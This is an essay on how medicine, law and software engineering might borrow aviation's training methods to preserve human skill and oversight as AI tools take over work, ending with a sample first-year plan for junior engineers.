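Airlines can plan training years ahead because landing an aircraft changes little from one decade to the next. AI coding tools have changed so much in a few years that a course on one assistant's weaknesses may soon be out of date.

Pilots also know more about how their automation fails. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic landing systems have crosswind limits, beyond which pilots may not use them. A language model has no such operating limits and can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Sankaranarayanan cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI improved their work on tasks within its abilities but lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. The consultants couldn't tell beforehand which tasks the AI could handle.

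A flight simulator can reproduce most of what a pilot sees and touches in the cockpit, but a client who has left out an important fact is much harder to simulate well. Airliners already have two pilots, so a new first officer can learn beside a check pilot without the airline adding anyone to the crew. An associate drafting a contract or a doctor reading scans usually works alone, so learning this way would require a second person.

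Pilots must pass a practical test for each type of airliner they fly and keep passing checks afterwards. Doctors and lawyers need licences too, but a licence may permit work that its holder cannot do. The surgical residents Beane studied could legally perform robotic operations they had barely practised. Software engineers generally need no licence.

The nuclear industry has rules like aviation's. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before resuming the job. Operators also take an operating test and practise certain abnormal events every year. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk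 AI systems to people with the necessary competence and training, but doesn't say how those people should keep their skills or show that they can work without the AI.

Aviation's safety record can't show which of its training rules work. Ong and colleagues cite research finding that passengers' risk of death has halved every decade, but aircraft and air traffic control have also improved.

Simulating failures is easier in software than in aviation. An engineer can copy a program, break the copy and repair it as often as necessary, at almost no cost and without endangering anyone. The copy behaves like the real program, whereas airlines have to buy expensive simulators to imitate an aircraft. Hospitals could make similar exercises from stored scans with known diagnoses, and law firms could use closed files in which the partners know what went wrong.

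### Manual practice before automation

Trainee pilots fly by hand long before they supervise an airliner's autopilot, and the cursor-tracking experiment suggests that this makes them better monitors. Several short experiments with programmers support the same conclusion. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who used AI averaged 89% on a coding assessment, while 26 who worked without it averaged 69% and took about eight minutes longer. But the unaided students scored higher both times they took a quiz on what they remembered. Right after the session, 85% of them accurately recalled a line of the code, compared with 48% of the AI users.

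Other results are more favourable to early AI use. *Knowledge Markers* describes a 2023 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which beginners with an AI code generator completed more Python tasks than beginners without one, and did no worse on later tasks when they worked without it. The three Polish doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI also found more adenomas on their own than the three who learned without it. Nobody seems to have compared junior lawyers who started with AI to those who started without it.

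To copy aviation, an employer would have to choose some early tasks for juniors to do by hand, and accept that the juniors will be slower than AI.

### Restricting trainees' access to AI

Ong and colleagues propose something close to this for medicine. They write that access to AI tools in patient care "should perhaps be restricted" until trainees have developed basic clinical competence. Their article is an opinion piece by clinicians and aviation specialists, including staff from Lufthansa's flight safety department.

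A trial with 111 medical students gives some support for withholding AI from beginners at first. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that correct AI explanations gave no significant benefit over no explanation, while misleading ones did harm. This suggests that beginners would lose little by starting without AI, but the trial didn't test the students later without it.

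Withholding AI from trainees can also harm patients, since trainees find adenomas in more patients when they use it. A hospital could avoid much of this harm by showing the AI's boxes to a mentor on a second screen while the trainee searches without them.

The restriction would be hard to enforce because trainee doctors can use AI on their phones, whereas a flight instructor can leave the autopilot off. In a survey cited by Tsim and colleagues, 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% reported no formal instruction in it. Ong and colleagues also don't define basic competence or say who would test it. In aviation, a trainee finishes each main stage by flying with an examiner.

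A milder rule would restrict when trainees see the AI's answer during a case. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) recommends that trainees form their own first diagnosis before looking. Its example is chest pain, which can have many causes. Of about 42.6 million visits to American emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage or narrowing of the heart's blood supply. A trainee who always starts from the AI's list of possible causes gets no practice at making their own. Under this rule, the patient still benefits from the AI a few minutes later, but nobody has tested whether it makes trainees better at diagnosis.

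### Phases for everyone or a decision for each task

In a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*, Ke and colleagues proposed a fuller version of the restriction, in which every medical student goes through the same three phases. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, adapts the phases to dentistry and adds tests for each.

In the first phase, students learn to reason without AI giving them answers, although they may use it as a study aid. Quinn would end this phase by giving them written and oral exams and having them interpret X-rays without AI. In the second phase, students look for errors in AI-written reports and compare their work with and without AI. In the third, they use AI with real patients alongside a mentor, but still take some tests without it.

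Tsim and colleagues would instead decide whether to allow AI for each learner and each task. On the first day of an emergency rotation, a second-year student would work out the possible causes of a patient's chest pain with an experienced doctor and no AI. A senior resident who had seen hundreds of such patients could use AI for the same task, but might still have to work without it on a condition they had rarely met. Greengrass also thinks the right amount of help depends on the situation, because the same doctor copes less well with an unfamiliar case or a heavy workload.

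The case for phases is mostly practical, because a school can write one rule, set one exam and explain both to everyone. Tsim and colleagues concede that phases also deal better with the slow, cumulative effects of using AI for years. But the task-by-task approach fits the way people learn, since they master different tasks at different times. A school that uses phases will make some students do without AI on tasks they have mastered, and let others use it on tasks they haven't.

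But someone has to decide which tasks a student has mastered, and students are bad at it. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined virtual patients, in which between 95% and 98% overestimated how well they had done. Mentors would therefore have to decide, repeatedly, for every trainee.

Even mentors could apply Tsim and colleagues' framework to the same student and reach opposite decisions. Tsim and colleagues would let a first-week student use AI to produce a first list of diagnoses for an unfamiliar case, because the task is beyond the student. Yet they would keep AI away from the second-year student with the chest-pain patient, although that student also has little relevant experience.

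Nobody has tested either approach. Cottingham (2026) reports in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* that the University of Cincinnati takes a third approach, giving students AI exercises from their first year. Laurah Turner, who leads that work, says researchers haven't yet done matched comparisons of the approaches.

Airlines already combine the two ideas. Every first officer needs the same certificate, but new ones still face limits on which landings they may make. A medical school could similarly set a short test, taken without AI, for each of perhaps 20 important tasks, and let students use AI on a task once they have passed its test. Mentors could then apply 20 clear rules instead of judging each case afresh.

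### Continued manual practice on real work

Aviation does less to maintain manual flying skills than its reputation suggests. The FAA recommends hand flying on passenger flights but does not require it. Gan and Gan describe a rule that airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the type within the past 90 days, but the rule does not measure how long they fly by hand. In 2016 government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual skills and could not easily find out how often they flew by hand.

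Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. The study was observational, so pilots who fly well may have chosen to fly more.

Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider "manual proficiency quotas", which would set a minimum amount of unaided practice for doctors. The FAA advises against quotas without evidence to support the number chosen, and nobody has such evidence for any medical task.

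A pilot who flies by hand on a clear day adds little risk, but a doctor who turns off the AI may miss a growth. In some work, the person can go first and the AI can check afterwards. A radiologist could read every tenth scan unaided and then run the AI before signing the report. An engineer could write a function by hand and have an agent review it before release. The patient or customer loses only some time. Checking afterwards doesn't work as well for colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to go back over the bowel wall to find whatever the software would have marked.

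Lawyers could draft one contract in ten this way, but clients may refuse to pay for the extra hours.

*Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes teaching software developers while they work. A second AI agent would occasionally teach the developer something about the code the first agent is writing, taking into account what the developer already knows. This would interrupt the work less than separate practice. But the coding agent would still do the reasoning, and the experiments with programmers suggest that people learn more when they do some of it themselves.

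### Simulators and rare failures

The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. The best evidence for practising with failures comes from the Berlin experiment, in which operators who had seen the diagnostic aid fail in training were much more likely to notice its next silent failure. But the 747 pilots who said they practised puzzling failures were no better at diagnosing new ones. Simulator sessions therefore need a varied and changing set of faults.

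Some surgeons already rehearse rare emergencies. Ong and colleagues cite eye surgeons who practise for vitreous loss, in which the gel inside the eye escapes during an operation. Most hospitals hold such drills irregularly, and the drills don't simulate AI errors. Ong and colleagues propose scenarios in which the AI fails, and unannounced "surprise breaks" from using the AI during ordinary work.

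In *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence*, Court, Beadle and colleagues (2026) describe how simulators might help train doctors who treat cancer with radiation. A simulator would insert a mistake from real incident reports, such as a missing outline of an organ, into a treatment plan. The resident would look for the mistake, get feedback at once and try another plan. They estimate from their own experience that simulation makes up only 3–8% of these residents' training. They warn that residents who do well on simulated plans may become overconfident with real ones.

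Software companies could do this almost immediately. When a reviewer catches a serious mistake by a coding agent, the company can save the faulty version and give it to juniors as an exercise. *AI Cosmos* offers some evidence that running and debugging code helps people learn. Learners who did this with an AI tutor gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those with an ordinary assistant (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Their advantage over learners who had an AI tutor but no workbench for running and debugging code was smaller and could have been due to chance.

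A law firm could take an old contract, remove the clause that protects the client and ask juniors to find the problem. Such exercises would be easy to make, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help juniors notice AI's mistakes in new contracts. In any profession, people can only rehearse failures that someone has thought of.

### Observation, first work and trained mentors

Only weak evidence supports airlines' observation flights, first flights beside a check pilot and mentoring courses for captains. Residents in robotic surgery could watch entire operations but learned little if the surgeon didn't hand over the controls, so trainees need to do some of the work as well as watch it.

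The Korean software team was right to give newcomers tiny jobs and then larger ones. Another engineer in Yu and Moon's interviews had received harder work early on because colleagues saw how diligently he did minor tasks and taught himself new skills, though nobody had planned this as training. Yu and Moon conclude that companies need to reserve such jobs for newcomers deliberately, because the normal pressure to save time will otherwise lead companies to give the work to AI.

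Mentors need their own training for work with AI. Tsim and colleagues suggest that a mentor ask why the trainee thought AI was suitable for the task, and whether the trainee can reconstruct the reasoning behind the AI's answer and say how it might be wrong. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a longer method called DEFT-AI, in which the mentor works through diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI.

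A mentor may know less about AI than the trainee does. Quinn argues that this needn't disqualify the mentor, because their main contribution is clinical judgement. But a mentor who can't recognise an AI system's plausible mistakes can't teach others to recognise them, so Quinn wants schools to train teachers before or alongside students.

Trainees also have to be honest about their doubts. Greengrass proposes keeping records of a doctor's reasoning with AI separate from any judgement of competence, because doctors will hide their uncertainty if they fear the records. Some pilots similarly avoided hand flying because they feared how their flight data would be used.

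### Regular tests without AI

Regular unaided tests look the easiest of aviation's remedies to copy. They need a set of cases with known answers, a room and an hour or two of someone's time. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests the people who grade its images, which Ong and colleagues describe as one of the few examples in medicine. Most doctors outside surgery never take such a test again after passing their specialist exams. For trainees, BMJ Group reports a call for in-person exams and practical stations that exclude AI.

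Software companies seldom test engineers after hiring them, but they could easily do so. Law firms could use the altered contracts.

The tests have to be long enough to measure skill reliably. An engineer who normally finds 70% of bugs might score 50% one month and 90% the next if the test has only 20 bugs. The tests should also include wrong suggestions from an AI system, because the experiment with brain scans suggests that people's scores without AI don't show whether they will accept wrong suggestions.

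| Remedy | What airlines do | Evidence in other fields | What other fields would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual practice first | Hand flying from the first lesson | Mostly favourable in short programming experiments; mixed in medicine; none in law | Early tasks reserved for unaided work |
| Continued manual practice | Recommended on passenger flights | Little | Cases that a person does first and AI checks afterwards |
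| Simulated failures | Required simulator sessions | Good for some surgical skills; almost none for catching AI errors | Exercises made from real mistakes |
| Observation and first work | Two observation flights, then 25 hours or more beside a check pilot | Interviews and fieldwork only | Small real jobs that grow |
| Trained mentors | Courses for captains | No test of trainees' later skill | Mentors with time and training in AI's mistakes |
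| Unaided tests | Regular proficiency checks | They reveal gaps; less clear that they improve practice | Banks of cases with known answers |

### Whether better AI will make the old skill unnecessary

Aviation's remedies may not be worth the trouble in ten years. Few people regret being slow at long division, because calculators do it for them. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* predicts that AI will assist doctors for now and automate more of their work later. If AI becomes much more reliable than people at a task, teaching everyone to do it by hand may waste years of training.

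Tsim and colleagues, citing Ke and colleagues, say that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to do certain operations without it and don't need to. But a surgeon sometimes has to switch to an open operation partway through, and the residents Beane observed still had to learn open surgery.

Some tasks are like using a calculator, which gives the right answer whenever the user presses the right keys, and a rough estimate will catch most slips. Formatting a discharge summary and writing correct syntax in a programming language are similar, because a mistake is easy to see or the computer rejects it. A contract is different because the AI may draft exactly what the junior asked for, and the junior may have asked for the wrong thing.

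Gan and Gan modelled mathematically what happens as an automated checker improves. A person adds less to a good checker than to a poor one, so an organisation that wants to save money gives its staff less practice when the checker is better. In one illustration, a person and the best checker together catch 99.3% of errors, but this falls to 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the worst checker, they catch 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it fails.

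These figures support the objection better than they may seem to. The better checker raises the share of errors caught by 12.5 percentage points while it works and lowers it by 53.5 points when it fails, so the organisation catches more errors overall with it unless it is out of action for more than 12.5 / (12.5 + 53.5), or 19%, of the time. This calculation overstates the loss, because in the model staff start to regain their skill as soon as the outage begins.

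It also treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error did ten times as much damage during an outage, the break-even point would fall to 12.5 / (12.5 + 535), or about 2% of the time. An organisation that checks product descriptions can probably let the skill lapse, but one that checks a power station's software probably can't, even if its AI rarely fails.

An organisation also cannot wait for a failure before retraining people. Suppose staff lose a tenth of their remaining skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To still have enough skill in the fourth month, they must start with about 1.37 times the amount they need (1 / 0.9³).

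A second AI system could check the first one's work, and might be cheaper than keeping people in practice. It would help most if the two systems made different mistakes. Someone would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed, but that might require fewer experts than checking everything does now. Improvements in AI are therefore a good reason to reconsider every year which skills juniors practise by hand, but not yet a good reason to drop the practice where mistakes are serious and hard to see.

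### Whether people learn supervision by supervising

If the job is to supervise AI, trainees might do better to start supervising at once, because skills are often narrower than people expect. Casner's pilots didn't seem to learn automation just by flying, and the Berlin operators became wary only of the kind of failure they had seen. An engineer who has only written code will probably need separate practice at reviewing an agent's code.

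But practice at supervising may not be enough. In the cursor-tracking experiment, students became better at monitoring after three days of steering but not after three days of watching. Computer science students who carefully reviewed an agent's edits understood their programs less well than the average student who had written a program themselves.

A course in supervision, with many kinds of planted mistakes and an explanation after each, might teach much more. To test this, researchers could randomly assign beginners to three groups with equal training time. One would write code, another would review faulty AI code and receive feedback, and the third would do half of each. Six months later, all three would look for new kinds of mistakes in AI-written programs.

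Until someone runs that experiment, the mixed course is the safest choice, because each half has some support and a company loses only half the training time if one of them doesn't work.

### A possible first year for a junior engineer

The plan below is for a graduate who can already program but has never worked on a large product. It assumes 46 working weeks of 40 hours, or 1,840 hours. The hours are invented because no study shows how many are enough.

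| Weeks | Main work | Hours a week by hand | Hours a week with mentor | Test without AI before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Small real changes; AI may explain code but not write it | 16 | 4 | Repair two of three unfamiliar faults, with 30 minutes for each |
| 11–22 | AI writes code; the junior explains each sizeable piece before using it | 10 | 3 | Repair two of three faults in AI-written code |
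| 23–34 | Reviews an agent's changes, some with planted faults | 6 | 2 | Find 32 of 40 faults and reject no more than 4 of 20 sound changes |
| 35–46 | Directs an agent through a whole feature, which the mentor reviews before release | 4 | 1 | Pass the review test again with new material |

The junior spends 400 hours working by hand, or 22% of the working year. For much of that time the junior is writing code the company can use, though more slowly than AI would. The mentor spends 112 hours on each junior. A mentor with four juniors would spend 448 hours, about a quarter of the year, or less if the juniors shared some sessions.

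For about an hour a week during the first ten weeks, the junior also watches the mentor direct an agent and explain why they accept or reject its work. Experiments support the manual coding in this stage, since programmers who worked without AI later did better on quizzes and repairs, but none of the experiments lasted ten weeks. The evidence for having juniors make small, real changes comes from interviews and researchers' observations of apprenticeships.

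The second stage has the most direct evidence. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, beginners who had to explain AI's code failed a later repair about half as often as those who used AI freely. The explanations had to cover how the parts of the code worked together and why, not just what each line did. Junior engineers could use the same standard. The mentor should check a few explanations in person, since a junior could ask another AI system to write them.

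In the third stage, the planted faults should vary from week to week. One might be a race condition that an agent has hidden with a short pause, and another might be a correct program that does something the customer never asked for. The evidence for this stage is indirect and comes mainly from the Berlin experiment.

A pass mark of 32 out of 40 separates strong reviewers from weak ones fairly well. A junior who normally finds 70% of such faults would reach it about one time in nine, and one who finds 90% would almost always reach it. The limit on rejecting sound changes stops anyone from passing by rejecting everything.

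No experiment supports the last stage, though it resembles a new first officer's flights with a check pilot. The mentor should choose a feature that the company can easily withdraw if something goes wrong.

A junior who passes a test early can move on, and one who fails gets another four weeks and a new set of faults. The company should use the tests to decide what work a junior may do, and should keep the junior's chats with the AI out of pay and performance reviews. After the first year, a shorter test every six months would show whether the skill is lasting.

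A company with enough juniors could randomly assign half of them to the plan and the other half to its usual training. After a year, both groups would take the same review test, containing faults that neither had seen.
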